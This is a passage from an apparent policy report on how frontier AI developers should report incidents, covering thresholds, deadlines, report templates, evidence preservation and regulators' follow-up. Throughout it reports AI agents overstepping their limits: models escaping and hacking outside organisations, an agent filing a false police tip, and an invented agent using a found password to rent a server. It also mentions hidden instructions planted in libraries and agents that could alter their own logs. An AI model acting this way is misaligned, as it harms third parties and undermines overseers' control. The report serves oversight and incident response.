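With twenty such developers, the authority would receive about 28,000 reports a year under the low threshold and 5,800 under the high one. The second figure is close to the number of data breaches reported in Ireland in 2025, many of which were far simpler to assess. For each developer, the low threshold brings in five more real incidents a month but also 88 more false alarms, or about 18 for each additional real incident. It is worthwhile only if the benefit of hearing early about a real incident is more than 18 times the burden of a false alarm. Under the high threshold, the authority may still learn of some of these incidents later, if the developer confirms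 and reports them.

The result depends heavily on how rare real incidents are. If only 2 alerts in 1,000 are real and everything else stays the same, the low threshold yields about 102 reports a month, of which 2% are real. Even under the high threshold, only about one report in eight is real. Anthropic's figures suggest that severe incidents can be far rarer. After finding the January break-in, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass marked 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, which is one incident per 2.3 million marked transcripts. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the marked transcripts would have produced 920 false reports alongside the four real ones. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the first pass looked only for internet access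 and milder events did not count. But it still rules out any law that treats a raw machine flag as reportable.

The right threshold also depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that an incident is real, *B* the benefit of reporting a real one early and *C* the harm from a false report. Reporting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the benefit is four times the harm, a developer should report at 20% certainty. If an agent may be loose in a power company's network and the benefit is 99 times the harm, 1% is enough. Nobody can measure *B* and *C* precisely, but requiring the same certainty for every incident is clearly wrong. A law can also reduce *C* by letting developers withdraw a mistaken report without penalty, as the EDPB does.

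### 24 hours, 72 hours or 15 days

The argument for a 24-hour limit is that someone else may need to act. Ortega proposes that limit, counted from discovery, so that a government agency can coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. A phone call on the first day would have helped RubyGems far more than a full account in the second week. A warning can also help other developers. OpenAI's disclosure of its models' escape in July prompted Anthropic to search its records, and by 30 July Anthropic had found and published three incidents of its own. But OpenAI's disclosure was public. A confidential report would have had the same effect only if the authority had passed it on, so the case for 24 hours depends, as under NIS2, on what the recipient does with the warning.

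In 72 hours a developer can usually read the logs, check that the agent has stopped and work out who is affected. It can file a first report without knowing why the model acted as it did. Anthropic had the facts needed for that report, the text of the false tip and the address of the police website, in its logs from the first day.

Fifteen days gives a developer time to rule out false alarms and send a report that comes closer to explaining the incident. OpenAI's voluntary periods suggest that this is a realistic length for an investigation. OpenAI allows six business days for cases that are ready for disclosure and twelve, a little over two weeks, for those that need a minor investigation. But these periods are for telling the public, which takes more care than a confidential report because the details may reveal unrepaired security flaws. OpenAI also expects to use its slowest track mainly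 for complex cases involving third parties, where somebody outside the company may be waiting for the information, and it may issue an initial notice before such an investigation ends. Fifteen days is too long to wait for a first report, but it is a reasonable target for the next one if the developer has already sent an early notice.

Tiered deadlines avoid having to choose one number. The Code of Practice sets its tiers by the type of harm, which the developer has to classify at a time when it may know very little about it. It also leads to an odd result in the warehouse, where the developer has ten days to report a death even if the same agent is still running elsewhere. Whether the danger is over is usually easier to establish, and it matters more to whoever receives the report:

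| What the developer knows | First report due after awareness |
|---|---|
| The agent, or a stolen copy of the model, may still be active, or outsiders need to act to protect themselves | 24 hours |
| The event is over, but it reached people or systems outside the company, or may have contributed to serious harm | 72 hours |
| The event is over and stayed inside the company, but defeated a control | 15 days, with similar events in one report |

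The 72-hour deadline would apply to the visa applications and the police tip. It would also apply to the January break-in, which was long over when Anthropic found it, unless the affected company still had a vulnerability to fix. The RubyGems incident would have had a 24-hour deadline if OpenAI had noticed the agents in May. A report on the message board between training runs could have waited 15 days.

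A developer that cannot tell which tier applies should use the one with the shorter deadline, since a 24-hour notice need only be a few sentences long. It may also have to change tiers as it learns more. For example, a developer might think on Monday that an escape is contained, then find on Thursday that it reached a customer's server and may still be going on. A new 24-hour period should then start on Thursday, regardless of how much of the original 15 days remains.

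## Writing the first report before the cause is known

A developer that has 72 hours or less to report needs a form it can complete mostly from its logs. The four items the GDPR requires (the nature and scale of the breach, a contact, the likely consequences and the measures taken) are a good starting point, but some need changes to fit an AI incident.

### From a breach report to an AI report

The first report should name a contact, much as under the GDPR, but this person should be able to get a model switched off at any hour. The report should also list the measures taken and, as in the EDPB's draft breach form, indicate how far they resolve the issue. This is useful because a measure may be only partial. For example, cancelling one password that an agent has misused does not stop the model from using another.

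Consequences are harder to predict. Fraud is the obvious next step after a thief copies a table of addresses, but the consequences of an agent's action that nobody can explain depend largely on whether the agent would do it again, which the developer does not know. The developer can still write a useful conditional entry, such as "if other agents find passwords like this one, they may use them too".

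The GDPR's counts of people and records affected need replacing. By those counts, the single form that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police is about as serious as a misdirected letter. An authority learns more from what the agent did, how many outside organisations and systems it reached, which passwords and permissions it held, and how long it went on before anybody noticed. A developer that reports how many incidents it found should also report how many logs it searched, because even a large search can miss a case, as Anthropic's did in July.

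Article 33 requires nothing about the AI model, so an AI form has to add several fields, including the exact model version. Versions of the same model may have different tools or safeguards (glossary of the EU's Code of Practice, in *AI Act Documents*), so users cannot tell from the name alone whether they are exposed. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a field for the software version. Its fields for serial, lot and firmware numbers suit physical devices such as hospital scanners better than a model in a data centre.

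The report should also list the safeguards in force at the time and any that the developer had switched off, as developers often do for tests. Otherwise the authority cannot tell whether the agent got past a working safeguard or faced none. The report should also say how the developer discovered the incident, because this shows whether the monitoring worked. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

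The first report needs more than one box for whether the model is still running, because the agent may have stopped while a program it started carries on, and the same version may be working for thousands of other customers. Sidhu and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the Commission's form, where the end date could mean the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Another field should list other systems that may have the same problem, including models that share training or tools.

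### Known, estimated or unknown

Sidhu and colleagues propose five principles for incident reports. Reports should be iterative, so the reporter marks each one as initial, follow-up or final, and an ID from the authority links reports on the same incident. They should be pragmatic, so the initial report covers only what a reporter can reasonably provide, and detailed technical information comes later. They should be epistemically transparent, which means that reporters mark their entries as known, estimated or unknown. The questions should be unambiguous. Finally, the reports should be analysable, with a machine-readable format that lets researchers compare incidents.

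The labels matter most when nobody knows the cause. Without them, "340 customers" might be a count from a database or a guess somebody made in a meeting, and the authority has to treat both alike. In the template that Sidhu and colleagues attach to their principles, the three labels apply to dates, numbers of people and economic damage, but they would be just as useful elsewhere. For the labels to mean the same in every report, a law would have to define them, for example like this:

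- **Known:** the developer has checked the entry against a record or another direct source.
- **Estimated:** the developer has partial evidence and can explain how it arrived at the entry.
- **Unknown:** the developer has no sound basis for an answer. It states whether it is still looking or has looked and found nothing.

The template separates causes from behaviour. One field is for what the system did or failed to do, with an instruction to avoid causal explanations. Another is for suspected contributing factors, with boxes for data, the model, user behaviour, outside factors and others, including "unknown". This separation protects both the developer and the authority, because a statement such as "the agent rented a server" stays true even if the investigation disproves an early suspicion that an attacker made it do so.

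The EDPB's draft form would work badly here. It divides known causes into internal or external, and malicious or non-malicious. An agent that acts without instructions fits none of these categories well, since it is not an employee and it is unclear what malice would mean in its case. Sidhu and colleagues' checkboxes are better, but a developer could tick all of them without telling the authority anything. The developer should also have to write a sentence on each suspected cause, giving the evidence for it or explaining how it could be tested.

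Two other frameworks are comparable. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission published its template on 4 November 2025. The template follows the list in the Code of Practice. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) describe the OECD's framework in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They narrowed 88 possible criteria to 29.

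| | Sidhu and colleagues | Code of Practice | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers, deployers, users and third parties | Developers that signed the Code | Anyone |
| Stage of the report | Initial, follow-up or final | Initial, intermediate or final, but the Commission's template has no clear field for it | No field |
| Missing facts | Known, estimated or unknown | Reporters may approximate dates and must record what is missing | 22 of the 29 criteria are optional |
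| Model or system | Name and version are mandatory | The model involved | Name and version are optional |
| Cause | Suspected factors, with "unknown" as a choice | Chain of events first, root cause analysis later | How the system relates to the incident is mandatory |

The OECD's seven mandatory criteria would suit a developer poorly. It could file a valid report without a date or the name of its model, but it would have to state how the system was related to the incident. The options include direct cause, contributing factor and human error, but not "unknown", although a reporter could write that under "other". The framework suits members of the public better, since they may not know which model a chatbot uses. Perset and colleagues let authorities make more of the criteria mandatory.

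The Code is closer to what a frontier developer needs. It requires information only to the best of the signatory's knowledge, or as act legal puts it, the duty is "not to know the unknowable immediately". But the first report must include the chain of events that led to the incident. A developer can write this as a timeline of what the model did, but will have to guess if the authority expects an explanation. Every form should copy the Code's entry for what the developer recommends that the authority do. Adding the three labels to the Code's list would probably give the best form.

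### A model first report

Alderfen, an invented developer, sells a coding agent. One customer, a parking company, has the agent update the software libraries in its billing program over a weekend. On Monday 8 March 2027 the customer notices a rented server on its cloud account that none of its staff ordered. It shuts the server down and writes to Alderfen, which confirms from its own logs on Tuesday at 2 p.m. that the agent rented it. Nobody knows why. The event is over but involved outside companies, so under the deadlines proposed in the previous section Alderfen has 72 hours. It files this report after 45 and a half:

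| Field | Entry | Label and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Report | First report, incomplete; 11 March 2027, 11:30 | Known |
| Contact | Head of incident response, by phone at any hour; can switch off the model | Known |
| Dates of the incident | 6 March, 02:14, to 8 March, 09:20 | Known: customer's cloud records |
| Awareness | 9 March, 14:00 | Known: Alderfen's incident log |
| How Alderfen found out | The customer reported an unfamiliar server on 8 March | Known: customer's email |
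| What the agent did | It found a cloud password in the customer's files, rented a server and ran a program there. Its instructions did not mention servers | Known: session log |
| What the program did | Unknown | Unknown: the cloud provider erased the disk at shutdown; Alderfen has asked for a backup |
| Model and version | Fen 3, version of 18 February, with command-line and internet access | Known: session log |
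| Safeguards in force | Automated monitoring, which raised no alert; no block on renting servers | Known: monitoring records and settings |
| Is this agent still running? | No. Its session ended on 6 March, and the server is off | Known: session log and cloud records |
| Is the model still in use? | Yes, by about 340 customers with the same tools | Estimated: February billing records |
| Has it happened elsewhere? | No other case in the first 18,000 of about 60,000 sessions | Unknown: the search continues |
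| Who is affected | One customer and its cloud provider. The billing program held only invented test data | Estimated: customer's statement, which Alderfen has not checked |
| Harm so far | About €190 in server fees | Estimated: 55 hours at the list price |
| Likely consequences | If the model is at fault, other agents may misuse passwords they find. If an outsider directed the agent, that person may have copied the customer's files | Unknown which applies |
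| Suspected causes | A hidden instruction in a downloaded library; a note in the customer's files that the agent took as permission; the model's training | Unknown: Alderfen has not tested any of them |
| Measures taken | The customer has changed the password. Alderfen has blocked its agents from renting servers, which does not stop them from misusing passwords in other ways | Known: change records |
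| Evidence kept | Session log, model version, monitoring records, downloaded libraries | Known: Alderfen's evidence list |
| Request to the authority | Ask cloud providers to look for other servers that coding agents rented without instructions | Not applicable |
| Next report | 25 March, with the completed search and tests of the library and the note; within 24 hours if another case turns up | Not applicable |

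The authority can act on this report even though Alderfen does not explain the incident in it and does not know the most alarming fact, what the program did. The authority can alert cloud providers the same day, tell other developers to check whether their agents use passwords they find, and ask the provider to hurry with the backup. Alderfen's staff could fill in most of the fields in an afternoon.

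### How first reports go wrong

Alderfen's engineers might favour the hidden instruction as the explanation, and under time pressure they could easily report "a malicious library hijacked our agent" as a fact. A reader can recognise such a guess because the report names a single cause but gives no evidence that could establish it, such as an examination of the library. If the guess is wrong, the authority will warn people about a harmless library while other customers' agents go on misusing passwords. The guess is also convenient because it makes the developer the victim of an attack.

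Unfounded reassurance is harder to spot. After searching 18,000 of the 60,000 sessions, Alderfen can truthfully write that it has found no other cases, but not that there are none. If two other sessions among the 60,000 contained the same behaviour, a random search of 18,000 would miss both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), even if Alderfen recognised every case it saw. The EDPB's draft form handles this well by distinguishing data that has probably leaked, though there is no evidence of it, from data that has not leaked, for which reporters should have reasonable evidence. An AI incident form should likewise require developers to give a basis for any "no" answer.

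A report that answers "under investigation" in every field contains nothing false, so it appeals to a cautious lawyer. An authority can spot the evasion because some answers need no investigation, such as the model's version, when the developer became aware of the incident, and whether it has switched the agent off. Meta's fine for leaving out facts it could have included suggests that an authority may punish this. The Commission's high-risk form discourages it somewhat by including fields for planned investigations and the expected date of the next report. A stricter form would require the developer to state what it is doing about each unknown and when it expects an answer.

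Too much detail can also do harm. If Alderfen found a hidden instruction and pasted it into the report, anyone who obtained the report could plant the same text elsewhere. A report is too detailed if a reader could repeat the attack from it alone. The OECD framework has an optional field for the steps to reproduce an incident. This field helps investigators, but it is risky because the OECD intends the framework for open submissions to its public incident monitor.

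The Code lets signatories redact a report as far as other EU law requires, which may not cover a dangerous piece of text. But it calls for a description of the evidence, which need not include the evidence itself. A developer can therefore describe the type of flaw, the affected products and how users can protect themselves, and send the exact text separately through a secure channel. Developers already have some practice with restricted sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* reports that six large AI companies agreed in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities with one another and to use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes.

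### The objection that early reports mislead

Those six companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum warns that reporting deadlines can lead to "premature and unreliable reports" if they are set as though the developer had already analysed the root cause or the full impact. An authority that relies on a mistaken report may warn the wrong people or restrict the wrong product. The company's engineers may also look less hard for other causes once it has told a regulator that a library was to blame, and its first report can look dishonest if it later changes its account.

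This is a good argument against requiring an explanation within 72 hours, but a much weaker one against a form that covers only what happened and what the developer suspects. Alderfen has named three possible causes without committing to any, so it will have nothing to retract if the investigation confirms one of them. If an entry turns out to be wrong, for example because the billing program did hold real customers' data, Alderfen needs to be able to correct it without a penalty.

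Existing rules offer only part of that protection. The EDPB's assurance covers only false alarms, so an AI law would have to extend it to honest mistakes about real incidents. The Commission's form for high-risk systems has a broader disclaimer, under which filing a report does not mean the provider has concluded that its content is complete or accurate, or that the system failed. The provider must still affirm that the information is correct to the best of its knowledge, but an estimate honestly labelled as one meets that standard. How far such a disclaimer would protect a company in court is a separate question.

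The GDPR cases give the reply some support, since none of the fines against Twitter, Booking.com and Meta was for an early statement that later proved wrong. That support is limited because no such statement was at issue in any of the cases. Anthropic's disclosure of its models' break-ins is more relevant, although it was public and voluntary. The company first reported three break-ins when there were four, but other developers could learn from those incidents weeks earlier than if it had waited for the full count.

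Dutch organisations tend to underrate the risk that serious cyberattacks pose to victims, which supports the objection. Labelling a "low risk" rating as an estimate would not have made it more accurate. Requiring organisations to give the basis for each rating would help more, because the authority could then see how little evidence some ratings had behind them. Labels can also get lost after the report arrives. An official who summarises Alderfen's report for a minister in two lines may well drop the word "estimated", and the minister will then repeat the number as a fact.

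No one appears to have published a comparison of first and final reports on AI incidents. Outsiders would struggle to make one, since California, New York and Illinois exempt the reports from their public records laws. If the reports labeled each entry as known or estimated, an authority could easily count how many of each had changed by the final report. If 2% of the known entries and 40% of the estimates changed, the authority would know which entries it could safely act on. If known entries changed as often as estimates, the labels would be worthless and the Frontier Model Forum's objection would be much harder to answer. The authority should also check whether nearly all the changes made the incidents look worse, which would mean that developers were understating them at first.

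## Follow-up reports, the final report and the authority's part

Alderfen, the fictional developer of the coding agent, promised the authority another report by 25 March. If it can miss that date without consequence and without anyone at the authority noticing, its first report does little more than give early notice of the incident. Staged reporting also needs compulsory updates, a rule for closing the case, and an authority that acts between reports.

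### When an update is due

CIRCIA makes a company supplement its report when substantial new information emerges, the EU's Code of Practice sets a four-week interval for updates, and the American state laws leave updates to the company. The same case would produce very different files under these rules. Suppose that on 18 March Alderfen finds a second customer whose agent used a password it had found to rent a server, and that on 2 April tests clear the downloaded library. After that, the investigation either continues for months without a result or stops because Alderfen has moved its engineers to a new product.

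| | Update when new facts emerge | Update every four weeks | Update at the company's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March: second customer found | Due now | Due 8 April | Never due |
| 2 April: library cleared | Due now | Due 8 April | Never due |
| April to July: no result despite hard work | Nothing due | Due 6 May, 3 June and 1 July | Never due |
| April to July: nobody is looking | Nothing due | Due 6 May, 3 June and 1 July | Never due |

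A duty to report new facts works well in March, while facts are coming in. From April it fails, because a company can comply by staying silent whether it is working hard or has given up. The duty even gives Alderfen a slight incentive to give up, since engineers who have stopped looking will not find anything it has to report.

With fixed intervals, the authority learns of the second customer three weeks late, and in a long investigation the reports may start to repeat each other. But a company that has stopped investigating must either admit it on 6 May or lie, and the authority can check its account of what engineers did in April against their work records. If updates are optional, the authority may hear nothing after the first report, or only the good news.

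A law should therefore combine the first two rules. The company would send an update immediately after certain events and otherwise report every four weeks until the case closes. Each scheduled report would have to list the tests run since the last one, their results, and the tests planned next. If several reports in a row show no progress, the authority could extend the interval to three months.

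Updates also create work for the authority. In the earlier example with invented numbers, twenty developers using the high threshold filed 480 first reports a month. If every case stayed open for twelve weeks, each would require two intermediate reports and a final one, so each month's cases would add 1,440 documents. Most of those cases would be false alarms or simple faults, so a developer should be able to close a case by marking the first report as complete, as the EDPB's draft form allows for data breaches.

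### What should force an immediate update

An update should not wait for the next scheduled date if it could change what the authority or somebody else does. That applies in at least these cases:

- **Somebody new is affected**, or a known victim has suffered more harm than the company reported. Anthropic's fourth break-in, which it found after publishing three, is an example.
- **The cause may reach further**, for instance because other models went through the same training.
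- **A claim was wrong**, such as Alderfen's statement that the billing program held only test data.
- **The danger has returned**, because a safeguard failed or the agent left a copy of its program running somewhere.
- **Important evidence is gone**, since the authority may be able to get a copy from someone else if it asks quickly.

The deadlines for first reports would also work for follow-up reports. The company would have 24 hours if outsiders need to act and 72 hours otherwise, counted from when somebody working on the case learns the new fact.

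Retractions that make an incident look less serious can be just as urgent. If the authority has told programmers to avoid the downloaded library, they will keep avoiding it, at some inconvenience, until Alderfen reports that it is harmless.

A follow-up should show each changed entry next to the old one. If the company overwrites its first report, an official has to compare two long documents to find out that "340 customers" has become 900.

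### What to keep from the first hour

Later reports depend on evidence saved before anyone knows whether it matters. Amazon Web Services (2026) found that its customers often lack prompt logs, model version histories and records of agents' decisions, and warned that evidence not collected before the incident "does not exist." Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* adds records of the tools an agent used and the changes in its memory. Sidhu and colleagues also want organisational records, such as approvals and documented safeguards, because the fault may lie in a human decision.

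| What to keep | What it can show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs and tool calls | What the agent read and did, in order | Automatic deletion after some days |
| The model's weights, version and settings | Whether the same model does it again | Engineers patch, retrain or withdraw the model |
| Files, libraries and web pages the agent read | Hidden instructions, or notes it took as permission | The owner edits them, or a temporary environment closes |
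| The agent's memory and its messages to other agents | What it carried over from earlier tasks | The next task overwrites them |
| Permissions and safeguards, with every change | Whether the agent got past a working control | Engineers correct the settings at once |
| Alerts and what reviewers did with them | When the company became aware | Nobody records why a reviewer dismissed an alert |
| Staff messages and approvals | Who knew what, and why somebody loosened a limit | Chat programs delete old messages |

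The duty to keep this material should begin at the first credible alert, before the reporting clock starts, because routine deletion does the most damage during the short investigation that follows.

Stopping an agent can destroy evidence too. Alderfen lost the program on the rented server that way, although copying the disk before the shutdown might have taken only a few minutes. When an agent is attacking a hospital, stopping it comes first, but a server that only costs money can run a little longer. The federal practices of NIST, NSA and CISA put both collecting evidence and shutting down unwanted activity in the response stage, so a company should rehearse them together. The practices also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which makes it harder for agents to coordinate. This infrastructure disappears after the task, so its logs need to be saved elsewhere while the task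 is running.

The agent should not be able to write to the place where its log is stored. The three agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and an agent with access to its own log could change it, deliberately or as a side effect of tidying up files. A copy held by a separate system would reveal the change.

A complete log can still mislead investigators, because it may include early instructions that the model no longer had when it acted. In a long session, the agent's software may have cut or summarised older text to make room. Investigators therefore need the exact text that reached the model at each step. Asking the model afterwards why it rented the server is of little use, since it will write a plausible explanation, true or not. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that current memory systems for agents may not let investigators trace what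 happened, particularly when several agents worked together.

Companies can also have far more data than they can search. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA has asked federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they can use the logs during an attack. For an AI developer, a fair test would be whether it can find, within a day, every session in which a given model used a given tool.

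Privacy is the main argument against keeping everything. Prompts contain medical questions, business secrets and private letters, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that people may still be identifiable after their names are removed. A preservation duty should therefore cover only the sessions in question and a limited set of similar ones, under restricted access. Stored weights carry a different risk. A model that the developer withdrew as dangerous would still be dangerous if someone stole it, so the stored copy needs the same protection as a model in use.

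### Closing a case without a cause

The federal practices recommend a root cause analysis and an after-action report, which reviews how the organisation handled the incident. A final report to an authority needs both. In Alderfen's case, the company would use the first to explain why the agent rented a server, and the second to explain why the monitoring raised no alert and the customer had to discover the server. Alderfen can fully explain the monitoring failure even if it never finds out why the agent rented the server.

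If Alderfen finds no cause, the final report should give the authority enough to judge whether the search was serious:

- the final account of what happened, with the remaining estimates and unknowns;
- each cause Alderfen considered, how it tested it and what it found;
- the evidence it lacks and why it lacks it;
- the measures it has taken, and which of the possible causes each one would cover;
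- the remaining risk, and what would make Alderfen reopen the case.

Alderfen's entry on the cause might read as follows:

> Alderfen has not established the cause. The downloaded library contained no hidden instruction. The first customer's files contained a note that the agent could have taken as permission, but the second customer's did not, so the note is a less likely explanation. Alderfen reran the first task 300 times, and the agent never rented a server. Alderfen could not examine the program on the rented server because the cloud provider had no backup. The model's training remains a possible cause, but Alderfen has no direct evidence for it.

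The 300 reruns without an incident are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1%. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs would get through 300 of them without an incident about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If 2,000 sessions a month resemble this one, the incident could still recur about 20 times a month. A final report should give such a figure with every failed attempt to reproduce an incident, and should mention any difference between the tests and the original conditions.

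Because the cause is unknown, the remedies have to work whichever explanation is right. Removing the customer's note would help only if the note caused the incident. Alderfen could instead stop its agents from using any password that the customer has not approved for the task, which would work whether the cause was a hidden instruction, a misleading note or a fault in the training. An authority should accept a final report that does not identify the cause only if it includes at least one measure that works for all the possible explanations.

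The law also needs a procedure for closing cases. The company could file its final report once the immediate danger is over, it has told the people affected, and it has either found the cause or tested the plausible ones. The case would close after 30 days unless the authority objected. A company with no new result for six months would have to file a final report or explain what further work is worth doing. This would prevent cases from closing too early, or staying open for years because nobody wants to report that the cause was not established.

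It should be possible to reopen a closed case. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or several. For reporting purposes, the simplest rule is to reopen the old case if the same model, or another with the same suspected cause, repeats the failure. The authority then sees at once that the remedy failed, which it might miss if the new event had a separate case number.

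### What the authority does between reports

An authority that receives several reports a day has to decide which to read first. CISA has revised its cyber incident form to help analysts prioritise reports and recognise attacks that might be linked, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). Recognising links matters at least as much for AI incidents. If three developers each report an agent that misbehaved after reading the same library, an official with all three reports can see a pattern that none of the developers can.

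An authority would do better to sort reports by the facts that set the reporting deadline, such as whether the agent is still running, than by companies' own severity ratings. Dutch organisations tended to rate even serious cyberattacks as low risks, and AI has no common severity scale. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set up its own scoring and leave a shared system to future work, so two developers could score the same event quite differently. A report that mentions a behaviour nobody has seen before should also get early attention, even if the damage was trivial.

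The authority should then answer each serious report within a few days with specific questions and a deadline. For Alderfen, it might ask why the customer list comes from February billing records, and whether the search covers sessions in which an agent found a password but did not use it. Such questions are easier to answer in the first week than long afterwards, when the Irish regulator had to ask Twitter similar ones.

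Outsiders can help check a company's account. Wei and Heim cite research on collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which found that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US aviation authority's database and added information to another 7% filed by others. A cloud provider or an affected customer could do the same for AI incidents, particularly where the developer has lost its own evidence.

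The authority also has to warn others at risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes the aim as timely notice of "actionable information to the right sets of actors". In Alderfen's case, the authority could tell cloud providers, without naming Alderfen, that coding agents have used passwords from customers' files to rent servers and that providers should look for servers nobody ordered.

Cybersecurity agencies already limit how far such a warning spreads by using the Traffic Light Protocol, under which the sender marks a document red, amber, green or clear. Red restricts it to named recipients, amber and green allow wider circulation, and clear, the marking the three federal agencies gave their practices, lets anyone share it. An authority could send details of an unrepaired flaw to a few security teams under red and a general warning to every developer under green.

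Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but if the authority shares nothing, other developers cannot learn from the incident. A good compromise is for the authority to keep the report confidential, send warnings at once and publish an account of the incident after the case closes, leaving out trade secrets and instructions for repeating an attack.

### Cal OES

Cal OES already runs a secure portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal, which is listed on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's page. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. These summaries could help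 Cal OES triage incidents. For example, if a developer wrote that its internal agents could not reach the open internet and one later did, the incident would deserve a closer look.

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers and allows it to review reports from the public. Cal OES can pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the act does not create a system for warning other developers. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. The first report may contain very little, because SB 53 covers so few incidents. Anonymity will also be difficult, because there are only a handful of large developers and readers may be able to guess whose model was involved from a single detail.

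Little is known about how many people at Cal OES handle these reports. *Trust but Verify*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), gives one small clue, because co-author Michael Chen has since joined the agency. Another co-author has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Three career moves are too few to prove anything about the job market in general, but Cal OES has to recruit from a small pool of specialists whom much richer employers also want.

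The Carnegie report counts the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. That is plausible, because later figures are comparable only if officials sort reports in the same way from the start. The report also says the state should ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. If the trigger for reporting is too narrow, triage cannot make up for it, because officials can sort only the reports they receive.

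### The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office has gone further than Cal OES in questioning companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading.

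Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They concern security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

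A purely voluntary scheme has no formal requests for information, so a company chooses which documents to provide and what to include in them. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a request must specify the information required and set a deadline, and a provider that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine. The AI Office used this power within weeks of getting it, which compares well with the years that European data protection cases have taken. But a request is only a first step, and the companies' answers do not appear to be public.

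The extent of the AI Office's authority is also disputed. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the AI Office could struggle to compel answers about some of the gravest incidents of 2026, because they happened in tests. The counter-argument is that an agent has left the research environment once it breaks into another company's computers, whatever the purpose of the exercise. The EU would do well to settle this in the text of the law, because otherwise a developer can contest each request before answering it.

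If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission has stronger powers. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall is too drastic for most incidents to be much of a threat in a dispute over a missing log, where fines for incomplete answers are more useful. In November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work and reviewed recent developments, including incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Office is therefore at least compiling incidents across companies, which it needs to do to find links between them.

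### Independent investigation of the worst incidents

The company still runs the investigation, even when an authority asks good questions. Its staff decide which logs to search and which explanations to test, and they may be investigating their own work. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It argues that the voluntary investigations so far, including those into the Hugging Face incident, produced concrete lessons but were too limited to answer important questions. The EU can evaluate a model itself, but its reporting rules do not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share the lessons routinely.

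GovAI also proposes that the law specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Both measures would make outside investigations much easier. The maintainers of RubyGems did not know in May whose agents they were dealing with, and an investigator who arrives four months later can only use logs that have been kept. Developers would also have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had done so.

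Cost is the weakest objection if the threshold is high. If a team of six needs four months for each case, ten cases a year would take 20 person-years of work, which a levy on the largest developers could easily pay for. Finding people with the right skills is harder. Wei and Heim note that AI incident investigation is still immature, and an outside team may be no better than the developer at explaining why a model acted as it did. Such a team could still establish what happened, whether the safeguards worked and whether the company's reports were accurate.

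Secrecy is a more serious problem, because investigators might see unreleased models, trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws. They could work on the developer's premises and leave the weights there. The developer could ask them to remove dangerous details from the published findings, but it should not have the final decision, because it could then delete whatever is embarrassing. Settling access in advance also helps. NIST, NSA and CISA already recommend partnerships with independent outside auditors and evaluators when preparing for incidents. A regular auditor knows the systems but may depend on the developer for its income, so the authority should choose the investigators for the worst cases.

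Delay is the hardest objection to answer. International air accident rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible, and in a year a developer may have replaced the model several times. Some findings would come too late, but others, about faulty test environments or ignored alerts, would also apply to the new models. Investigators could also publish each finding as soon as it is solid. The developer should not have to postpone repairs in the meantime. If it has preserved a copy of the original model and its environment, investigators can work on that copy while engineers fix the version customers use.

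## Why developers may delay or understate, and what the rules can do about it

A reporting duty depends on the company to recognise an incident, start the reporting clock and fill in the form honestly. The GDPR relies on controllers in the same way, but a frontier developer usually has more to lose by reporting and less reason to expect that anyone will discover an incident it doesn't report.

### A controller and a frontier developer compared

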